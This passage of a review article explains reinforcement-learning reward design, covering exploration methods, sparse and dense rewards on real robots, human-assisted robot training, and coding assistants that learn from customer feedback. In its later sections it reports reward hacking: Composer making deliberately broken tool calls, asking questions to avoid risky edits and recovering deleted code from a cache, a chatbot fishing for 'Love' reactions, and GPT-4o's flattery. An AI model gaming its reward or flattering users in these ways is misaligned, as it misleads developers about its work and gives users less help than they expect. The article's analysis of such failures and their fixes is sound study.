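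Some bonuses need no training. RE3, which is included in Yuan and colleagues' library, passes each observation through a fixed random network. The bonus is larger the further the resulting features are from their nearest neighbours among earlier observations. Finding those neighbours still takes computation, but the agent has no second network to update.

### Exploring by retrying

Nishimori and colleagues' own method, RePPO, uses no curiosity bonus. It scores a policy by the best result expected from several tries, instead of the average result of one.

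Suppose a robot knows that a parcel worth 1 is behind one of two doors, with a 75 per cent chance that it is the right-hand one. With only one try, the robot should always choose the right-hand door, for an expected result of 0.75. Now suppose it gets two tries, keeps the better result, and chooses the right-hand door with probability p each time. Its expected result is

0.75 × [1 − (1 − p)²] + 0.25 × [1 − p²]

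This peaks at about 0.81, when p = 0.75. Always choosing the right-hand door would give only 0.75, because a second look behind the same door adds nothing. The robot therefore has a reason to try the other door a quarter of the time, even without a reward for novelty. If it knew where the parcel was, the best policy would be to go straight there, however many tries it had.

In a full task, the agent usually can't go back and try again from the same state. RePPO instead uses its current Q-values to estimate what the best of several actions would be worth. It sorts the values and applies a formula, so the number of tries doesn't affect the amount of computation and doesn't have to be a whole number. On a set of simplified Atari games, settings between 1.2 and 1.4 tries worked best. This calculation happens during learning, so it doesn't delay the agent's actions.

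On Craftax, RePPO with 1.2 tries scored 11.87 per cent, level with the best agents in the table. It took about as long to train as PPO and less time than PPO with RND. On the simplified Atari games it was slower than PPO. Part of the extra time came from estimating a value for every action instead of one for each state, and about as much came from sorting the values and applying the formula.

RePPO does not fully replace curiosity when rewards are very sparse. Nishimori and colleagues found that it behaved mostly like a method that makes individual actions more random, rather than one that searches systematically for distant states. In the corridor with resets, all Q-values start at zero, so the best of several tries at first looks no better than one try, and the method gives the robot no direction, whereas a count bonus would. The version they tested also requires a small set of separate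 actions, such as left and right, though the researchers have since extended the idea to continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint.

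## Do real robots learn better from sparse or from dense rewards?

A physical robot can't run faster than real time, so slow learning takes up hours of machine time and often a person's time too. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares sparse and dense rewards on a reaching task. The agents with the dense reward learned faster but ended up with slower policies.

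Their sparse reward was −1 on every step until the agent reached the goal. They call this a minimum-time task, because the agent can reduce its total penalty only by finishing sooner. Koenig and Simmons had analysed the same penalty for tabular agents.

### Three rewards for one arm

The main comparison took place in simulation. An arm with two joints had to move its fingertip to a randomly placed target and keep it there. The target was larger in the easy version than in the hard one. The researchers trained 30 agents with each of three rewards, using the off-policy algorithm SAC with the same settings throughout:

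- The distance-based reward was minus the distance to the target on each step, or +1 inside the target. Every episode lasted 1,000 steps.
- The contact reward was +1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere, also for 1,000 steps.
- The minimum-time reward was −1 on every step. The episode ended only when the fingertip was inside the target and almost still.

Agents with the distance-based reward learned fastest. Those with the minimum-time reward took the longest to learn, and their progress was more erratic. The researchers then tested the final policies in episodes of 5,000 steps.

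| Reward | Steps to target (easy / hard) | Steps spent in target (easy / hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance-based | 56.9 / 70.2 | 4,174 / 4,007 |
| Contact | 49.6 / 72.4 | 4,033 / 3,825 |
| Minimum-time | 18.5 / 43.0 | 4,492 / 4,289 |

Vasan and colleagues describe the minimum-time policies as about three times faster on the easy version and twice as fast on the hard one, but the averages for the hard version give a factor of only 1.6. On the hard version, the minimum-time agents even earned more of the distance-based reward than the agents trained on that reward.

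### Why did the slower learners end up faster?

Vasan and colleagues point out that a hand-written dense reward can bias an agent towards the designer's idea of a solution. That can't be the whole explanation, because the contact reward contains no such guidance and its policies were just as slow. It also asks for almost the same behaviour as the minimum-time reward. If an agent arrives after n steps and then stays in the target for ever, its returns at γ = 0.99 are

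contact: 100 × 0.99ⁿ

minimum-time: 100 × 0.99ⁿ − 100

The two always differ by 100, so they rank arrival times identically.

A more likely cause is the amount of practice. With episodes of 1,000 steps, an agent sets out for the target only 500 times in 500,000 steps of training, and it spends much of the rest of each episode sitting in the target. A minimum-time agent that arrives in 18.5 steps starts again immediately, so it makes 500 journeys in fewer than 10,000 steps.

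The network's initial value estimates may also matter, since they are near zero, which is optimistic for the minimum-time reward but not for the contact reward. The experiments did not separate these explanations.

### Testing a sparse reward before training

An agent with the minimum-time reward stores the same reward in every record until it reaches the goal. Its network's value estimates all drift towards −100, so the agent has little basis for preferring one action to another.

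Vasan and colleagues found a simple way to predict whether an agent will get past this stage. They let the untrained policy move at random for 20,000 steps and count how often it reaches the goal. From their simulations, they judged that 10 hits were enough. SAC learned from 256 stored records at a time, so the average number of goal records in a batch was

256 × 10 / 20,000 = 0.128

or about one batch in eight. With a single hit in 20,000 steps, it would be one batch in 78.

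The test takes about 33 minutes on a robot that acts 10 times per second, and about 13 minutes at 25 actions per second. That is little time compared with a failed training run, but the result is only a rough guide. If hits occur independently, chance typically moves a count of 10 up or down by about three, so a robot with 8 hits may be as good a candidate as one with 12.

A designer can often increase the number of times a robot reaches its target by changing the time limit, after which the robot starts again from another position. In the minimum-time task, the target stays in the same place after a reset, and the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step, including the steps that the reset takes. If the limit is 100 steps and a reset takes 20, an agent that runs out of time three times and then reaches the target in 25 steps has a return of 3 × (−120) − 25 = −385. The agent therefore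 can't escape the penalty by running out of time, and the designer can change the limit without changing the task.

The table shows the average number of hits in 20,000 random steps. In the third task, the agent has to swing a ball on a string into a cup.

| Time limit (steps) | Easy reaching | Hard reaching | Ball in cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.4 | 9.0 | 13.9 |
| 10 | 49.4 | 11.7 | 47.2 |
| 100 | 26.6 | 9.5 | 17.8 |
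| 1,000 | 13.2 | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 10.7 | 5.7 | 0.6 |

Agents learned better with the step limits that produced more hits. A long limit can leave a random policy stuck somewhere useless, while a very short one gives it no time to swing the ball. Even a limit of one step produced some hits, but these must have come from starting positions right beside the goal. A robot that always starts far away wouldn't get them. Frequent resets also take time on a real machine. With a limit of 10 steps, the 20,000-step test could require nearly 2,000 resets.

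### Four robots that learned from scratch

Vasan and colleagues then used the test to set up four tasks on real robots, which learned from camera images without demonstrations. An attempt ended when the target filled a certain share of the image, such as 20 per cent for the sticky note.

| Robot | Task | Time limit | Hits in 20,000 steps | Robot experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | Move its camera to a bean bag | 3, 6 or 30 s | 12.6, 13.0 or 7.8 | 1.1 hours |
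| UR5 arm | Move its fingertip to a red shape on a screen | 6 s | 14.4 | 1.1 hours |
| Create, a wheeled robot | Drive to a green sticky note | 15 s | 18.8 | 1.25 hours |
| Vector, a small wheeled robot | Find its charger | 30 s | 11.0 | 4.4 hours |

The researchers ran each task five times, and the robots learned all four. They report training times of two to three hours. The times in the table exclude resets and battery charging. Vector took longer than the others partly because it acted only 10 times per second.

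On the two arms, they also trained policies with a dense reward for bringing the target close and keeping it centered in the image. The minimum-time policies stayed on the target longer than these but were only marginally faster. The large gain in speed therefore comes from one simulated arm. The evidence from real robots is that a sparse reward can do slightly better than a dense one on tasks that random movement sometimes solves.

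### What if the robot never reaches the goal by chance?

Random movement may bring a camera near a bean bag, but it is very unlikely to push a memory card into its slot. One option is to start with an easier goal and gradually make it stricter during training, as Vasan and colleagues demonstrated on both arms. For harder tasks, researchers usually keep the sparse reward and have a person help the robot reach the goal.

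HIL-SERL is the best-known system of this kind. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it works:

1. A person collects about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to tell them apart and gives a reward only when the task is complete.
2. The person guides the robot through the task 20 to 30 times.
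3. The robot practises by itself. When it gets stuck or heads for trouble, the person takes over with a 3D mouse, corrects it and lets go.

Half of every training batch comes from the demonstrations and corrections. If a demonstration has 100 steps and a batch has 256 records, the 128 human records include about 1.3 successes on average, even before the robot has succeeded once. This is ten times the level that Vasan and colleagues considered sufficient.

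HIL-SERL's final policies succeeded in every test, with 100 tests for each single task. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, though fitting a timing belt with two arms took 6. Robots that only imitated people, mostly with the same amount of human help, succeeded about half the time. They averaged 9.6 seconds per task, compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL.

On three tasks, Luo and colleagues also varied the human help.

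| Training | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human help | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Demonstrations show the robot what success looks like, but they may not cover the situations its own mistakes lead to. Corrections cover those situations because they begin where the robot went wrong.

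The classifier is still a proxy, so a robot that found a position the classifier wrongly accepted would earn the full reward without finishing the task. The classifier's accuracy is usually above 95 per cent, and the researchers add examples if it mistakes failures for successes.

### Faster training with less human help

Help from a person creates a new credit assignment problem. When a person corrects a robot's mistake and the attempt succeeds, the reward raises the value of every step, including the mistaken ones. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACT, which uses a model of the task's normal progress to find the steps where the robot went wrong before the person took over, then lowers their values.

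*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also learns from successful human actions how valuable each stage of the task is, and penalises estimates that fall below this level. When the researchers removed this part, success at routing two cables fell from 95 to 47 per cent. The method's reward resembles the minimum-time reward, with a penalty for every step and a positive reward for success.

AutoSERL replaces the person's corrections with a program. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded a single demonstration for each task. If the robot strays more than two centimetres from the relevant part of that path, the program moves it back, unless this would mean going backwards. If the robot gets stuck near the object, the program backs it away and replays part of the demonstration. A person still has to mark each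 success.

All three teams ran HIL-SERL on their own robots for comparison.

| Method | Human help | Success | Training time | HIL-SERL on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | 20 demonstrations and corrections | 82.5% on average | 63 minutes on average | 58% in 81 minutes |
| AutoSERL | 1 demonstration | 100% | 8 to 45 minutes | 100% in 6 to 70 minutes |
| ReF-HIL | 20 demonstrations and corrections | 92 to 100% | 18 to 63 minutes to reach 90% | 0 to 17% |

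HIL-SERL's results range from complete failure to complete success, so its original figures do not reliably predict what another laboratory will get. The robots, tasks and human operators all differed. AutoSERL's tests were also easier in that the robot and objects started in the same positions every time. SiLRI, a method from 2025, did better than HIL-SERL on three of the five ReF-HIL tasks but never got above 55 per cent.

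Training time alone understates the human effort. In the PACT experiments, people controlled the robot for 32 per cent of steps with PACT and 47 per cent with HIL-SERL. If those steps took a proportional share of the time, people steered for about 24 and 40 minutes per task. Somebody also had to watch the robot for the rest of the session. Robots usually need less help as they improve. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), which trained robots that move around while handling objects, the share of steps needing help fell from 15–20 per cent to at most 3 per cent.

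Demonstrations also take time to record. In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) needed 30 to 60 minutes for 100. Their method starts with a policy that imitates only 20 demonstrations, then learns corrections to that policy. After ten minutes of further training, it beat HIL-SERL on all five of their tasks.

Res-HIL also turns each human correction into extra rewards. The step that came i steps before the person took over receives a penalty of

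λρⁱ

where i = 0 is the last step before the takeover, λ sets the size of the penalty and ρ how quickly it fades. With λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the last three steps lose 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025. These penalties are not potential-based, so they could in principle change the best policy. The researchers limit how many takeovers per attempt can trigger them, so that they don't outweigh the reward for success.

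The reward in these systems may be sparse, but the robot also gets a good deal of other feedback. Keeping success as the goal allows the robot to improve on its teacher. One AutoSERL policy inserted a plug in 54 steps after a demonstration that took 99. Rewarding closeness to human actions can prevent this improvement. When ReF-HIL was run with a constant penalty for departing from its human-based reference policy, success at cable routing after 70 minutes was 45 per cent instead of 90.

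None of the comparisons in the table included a robot trained with a dense reward, so they don't show that a sparse reward with human help is better than a well-designed dense one.

### Counting the time spent on the reward

Luo and colleagues chose a sparse reward for HIL-SERL partly because dense rewards take a long time to design and must be redesigned for each task. Published training times normally exclude training with rewards that engineers tried and discarded.

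*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied this process in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's true objective is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. A designer chooses four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues first tested 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning. Rewards that worked well at one discount factor often worked badly at another. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Changing the learning algorithm also changed the rankings. The researchers call a reward overfit if it suits the algorithm and settings used to develop it but does worse than another reward across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

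Vasan and colleagues tested all three rewards on the simulated arm using one algorithm with the same settings. A different algorithm or different settings might have changed the size of the gaps between the results, or even the ranking of the rewards.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to train the best agent they could. Every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward, yet 97 per cent of participants added shaping. Just over half submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout of the grid. Of the 22 participants whose rewards could be checked for overfitting, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their submitted one with at least one standard algorithm.

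The most common mistake was to rate how good each situation was without adding up the rewards over time. One participant gave the agent 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both. The policy that earned the most reward was to stay at the water and drink forever, much like the corridor robot that loops beside its goal.

Participants tried about four rewards each. If an engineer has to train a robot fully on each of four dense rewards, this saves robot time only if the robot learns more than four times as fast with a dense reward as with a sparse reward that works the first time. The sparse reward also takes preparation, such as the goal-hit test or the demonstrations. Finding a good dense reward can still be worthwhile if many robots use it, but this is less certain when the algorithm changes, because the reward may be overfit to the original one.

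Language models can take over much of this trial and error, as Claude Haiku did in the grid tasks described earlier, but the search requires a lot of experience. In one example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), five rounds of ten rewards, with a million steps per reward, use 50 million environment steps. At 10 steps per second, that would take one real robot 58 days, so such searches have to run in simulation.

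People also need to check the resulting policies. In simulated walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, but human raters judged all nine to move unnaturally. In another simulation, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

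## What happens when a deployed product keeps learning from its users?

A company can reward its coding assistant based on how customers respond to its work, such as whether they keep it, undo it or complain. The company then doesn't need to simulate users, which Jackson and colleagues at Cursor consider harder than simulating the computer. But these responses are still a proxy for what customers want, and a flaw in the reward can now affect a product that people rely on.

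Cursor trains two products this way. Tab suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole requests. Most public information about both comes from Cursor.

### Tab and the value of staying silent

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the simpler case. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and for each one it either shows a suggestion or shows nothing. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, showing the suggestion earns on average

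0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The best policy is therefore to show a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. This version of the reward would be the same for a closing bracket as for ten correct lines, so an agent could score well with trivial suggestions. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size.

The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. If the second figure is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so programmers got about as much help with fewer interruptions. An open reproduction, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), also reports large gains, but it used an AI judge instead of users, so it can't confirm Cursor's result.

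### Composer's five-hour loop

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described a similar loop for Composer. In each five-hour round, Cursor converts billions of tokens (word fragments) from customers' sessions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. Cursor then runs a series of tests on the new version, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its engineers, and releases it only if the tests show no significant decline.

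The speed keeps the training data on-policy, or nearly so, meaning the data come from the version being trained. Suppose version A rarely asks its customers questions, and they like the few it asks. Training on A's records makes version B ask more. If B asks too many, its customers will be annoyed, but A's records don't show this, so further training on them would make the problem worse.

The feedback is also noisy. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explains that a simulator can run 16 or 128 attempts at the same task and compare them, while a customer's request produces only one. If the customer complains, the attempt may have been poor, but the task may also have been hard or the customer impatient.

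Random variation averages out only over many responses. Suppose customers send a dissatisfied reply after 10 per cent of responses, and a new version lowers that rate to 9.7 per cent, a relative reduction of 3 per cent. Cursor would need nearly 80,000 responses from each version to distinguish that change from chance at two standard errors.

| | Tab | Composer, learning from deployment | Composer 2, in simulation |
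|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | 1 | 1 | A group |
| Reward based on | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Customers' responses and the agent's edits | Quality of the code and the agent's behaviour |
| Time per update | 1.5 to 2 hours | About 5 hours | 5 to 15 minutes |
| Who or what bears the cost of a bad attempt | A customer | A customer | Cursor's computing budget |

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes the simulated training in the last column as asynchronous. Some machines run the model's attempts while others update its weights, and the model can receive new weights even in the middle of an attempt. In the live loop, training has to wait for customers to try the latest version. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2, says in the interview that the processors are idle for much of that time.

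Cassano adds that the live loop can't create a model from scratch and that simulated training has to come first, because customers would not use a bad model and so would give no feedback.

### What Cursor measured

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different customers.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
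| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. Cassano declined to discuss the reward in the interview, so outsiders can't tell how much these measures overlap with the reward Composer trained on. If they overlap closely, the test shows that training raised the proxy but is weaker evidence that it improved the true objective.

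### Broken tool calls

Composer works by calling tools, such as commands that read a file or run a program. Cursor originally left examples with invalid tool calls out of the training data, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward.

Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability p earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average.

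| Chance of success | Honest attempt | Broken call, left out | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

On the harder task, making a broken call was better for the agent than making a genuine attempt. Broken calls were missing from the data, so training couldn't reinforce them directly. But training kept making genuine attempts at hard tasks less likely, and because the probabilities of the agent's options add up to 1, broken calls became more likely.

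Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. With a penalty of −1, an honest attempt is better than a broken call if it has any chance of success. A penalty of −0.5 would leave the loophole open on the hardest tasks, like the partial penalties in Countdown-Code.

### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. Asking a clarifying question carried no risk of a penalty for bad code, because a question contains no code, so Composer began to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Some of these questions were useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking more. Without a change to the reward, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, though Jackson and colleagues do not describe the change.

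Tab also gets a reward of zero when it shows nothing, but that doesn't interrupt anyone, whereas a question takes up the customer's time. With the rewards of +1 and −1 from the last example, an agent with no penalty for asking will ask a question whenever an edit has less than a 50 per cent chance of success. A penalty of 0.2 per question would lower that threshold to 40 per cent. No single penalty suits everyone, because users differ in how often they want the agent to check with them, as Cursor's Lee Robinson points out in the AI Engineer talk *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026).

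This exploit could improve one of the measures in Cursor's A/B test, the share of edits that last. Suppose Composer receives 80 easy requests, where 90 per cent of its edits last, and 20 hard ones, where 40 per cent last. If it edits every time, 80 of its 100 edits last. If it only asks questions on the hard requests and never edits, 72 of its 80 edits last, so the share rises from 80 to 90 per cent although customers get eight fewer lasting edits. Cursor's published results do not include how often each version in the test made an edit, so the 2.28 per cent gain in this measure is hard to interpret on its own.

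### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that learning from deployment increases the risk of reward hacking, because the agent can exploit any part of the system, from data collection to the reward calculation. But they also argue that hacking is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and are less likely to tolerate cheating, so each attempted hack helps reveal a flaw in the system.

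Users can provide this check only if they notice the failure and the reward records their response. Both of Composer's exploits got past the check. Customers could see that a broken call had not done the job, but Cursor discarded those examples. They could also see when the agent asked a question instead of writing code, but the reward did not penalize this.

Developers can also find bugs without reports from users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how, during simulated training, the model recovered a deleted part of a program from a leftover cache file. Monitoring tools helped Cursor find the problem. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also automates the repairs. It patches a flawed test while training continues, but leaves the reward for the attempt that exposed the flaw unchanged, so the agent has no incentive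 to hide its exploits. In 20 experiments, this reduced reward hacking from 36.9 to 0.06 per cent, and worked better than penalising suspicious attempts or leaving them out of the data.

Programmers can easily notice some failures, such as code that won't run, but other failures take longer to appear. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security hole in the edit may go unnoticed for months, and until then the edit looks good.

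Most users also say little about quality. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) analysed sessions between a coding assistant and senior engineers at its own company. An AI judge labelled 76.6 per cent of the engineers' replies as neutral, 20.0 per cent as negative and 3.5 per cent as positive. A system that treats a lack of complaint as approval will therefore reward a lot of work that nobody has checked.

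Users can also reward the wrong behaviour. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Meta chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, which users gave to about 0.1 per cent of its messages. A separate model predicted which responses would earn one. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the reaction rates of ten earlier versions of the chatbot, so it looked like an excellent proxy before training.

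In a live test, a small weight on this reward increased Love reactions by 9.7 per cent, and a larger weight increased them by 28 per cent. But both weights lowered the chatbot's helpfulness score, the larger one by more. Too much training on the reward also taught the model to end conversations with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave the reaction when closing a conversation, so these phrases were an easy way to prompt it.

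OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI later concluded that this and other changes may have contributed. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had found the model slightly off, but OpenAI released it because it did well with users in A/B tests. Users' public complaints, rather than their ratings, led the company to withdraw the update.

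### When feedback takes hours

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks in the background, with users returning only every few hours. A customer who gives Composer one ten-minute task after another can judge 48 results in an eight-hour day, but only two if each task takes four hours. Each judgement of a longer task is more informative because it covers a finished piece of work, but the reward becomes sparse again.

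Longer tasks also make it harder to keep the data fresh. If a task takes six hours and Cursor releases a new version every five hours, the version that started the task is out of date when the customer responds. Cassano says Cursor has been shortening its cycle but will eventually have to lengthen it again. The agent would then learn from fresher data but improve less often.

Credit assignment gets harder too. In simulation, Composer 2's training applies the final reward to everything the agent wrote during a task, including the summaries it makes when its context fills up, so a successful attempt reinforces mistakes along with good decisions. In Composer 2.5's training, an attempt could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one call to a nonexistent tool among hundreds of valid calls hardly changed the final reward.

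Cursor dealt with this by adding feedback at the point of the mistake. The training system inserts a hint there, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates what the model would do with it. It then trains the model to behave more like that without the hint. This gives the model denser feedback, but someone has to choose which behaviour to correct and write the hint, so the method brings back some of the judgement needed to write a reward by hand.

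### Using feedback without a live loop

A company can also learn from its users without training directly on their responses. In the talk, Robinson describes how Cursor uses ratings, comments and A/B tests to find weaknesses, then builds tests and simulated training tasks that target them. This is slower than a five-hour loop, but the company can run many attempts at each task and inspect the results before customers see them.

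Snowflake took a similar approach with an autocomplete tool for database queries. It used employees' editing sessions to build its tests and an AI judge to provide the reward. The new model made 20 per cent more suggestions and customers accepted 26.35 per cent of them, up from 17.80 per cent, so the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 78 per cent. However, Snowflake compared two separate weeks and also changed the model and its other training, so the gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone. At Cognition, employees who tried a bug-finding agent reported that one version flagged bugs constantly, which the training reward had not prevented.

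The Qwen Team trained on its engineers' recorded responses instead of running a live loop. When the model only imitated the recorded sessions, leaving out the parts that engineers had disliked reduced its average score on three coding benchmarks from 41.8 to 37.2 per cent. A method that kept those parts and trained the model to avoid them did better than plain imitation on all five of the team's main benchmarks. Keeping the failures in the training data was more useful than removing them, as it was with Composer's broken tool calls.

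A company can also use live results to decide which changes to keep. *AgentX* (2026) describes a recommendation system in which AI agents propose changes to the code and A/B tests on real traffic provide the reward. Separate safety limits can block a change even if its main result is good. A similar limit on Composer's editing rate could have blocked a version that avoided difficult edits, however high its reward.
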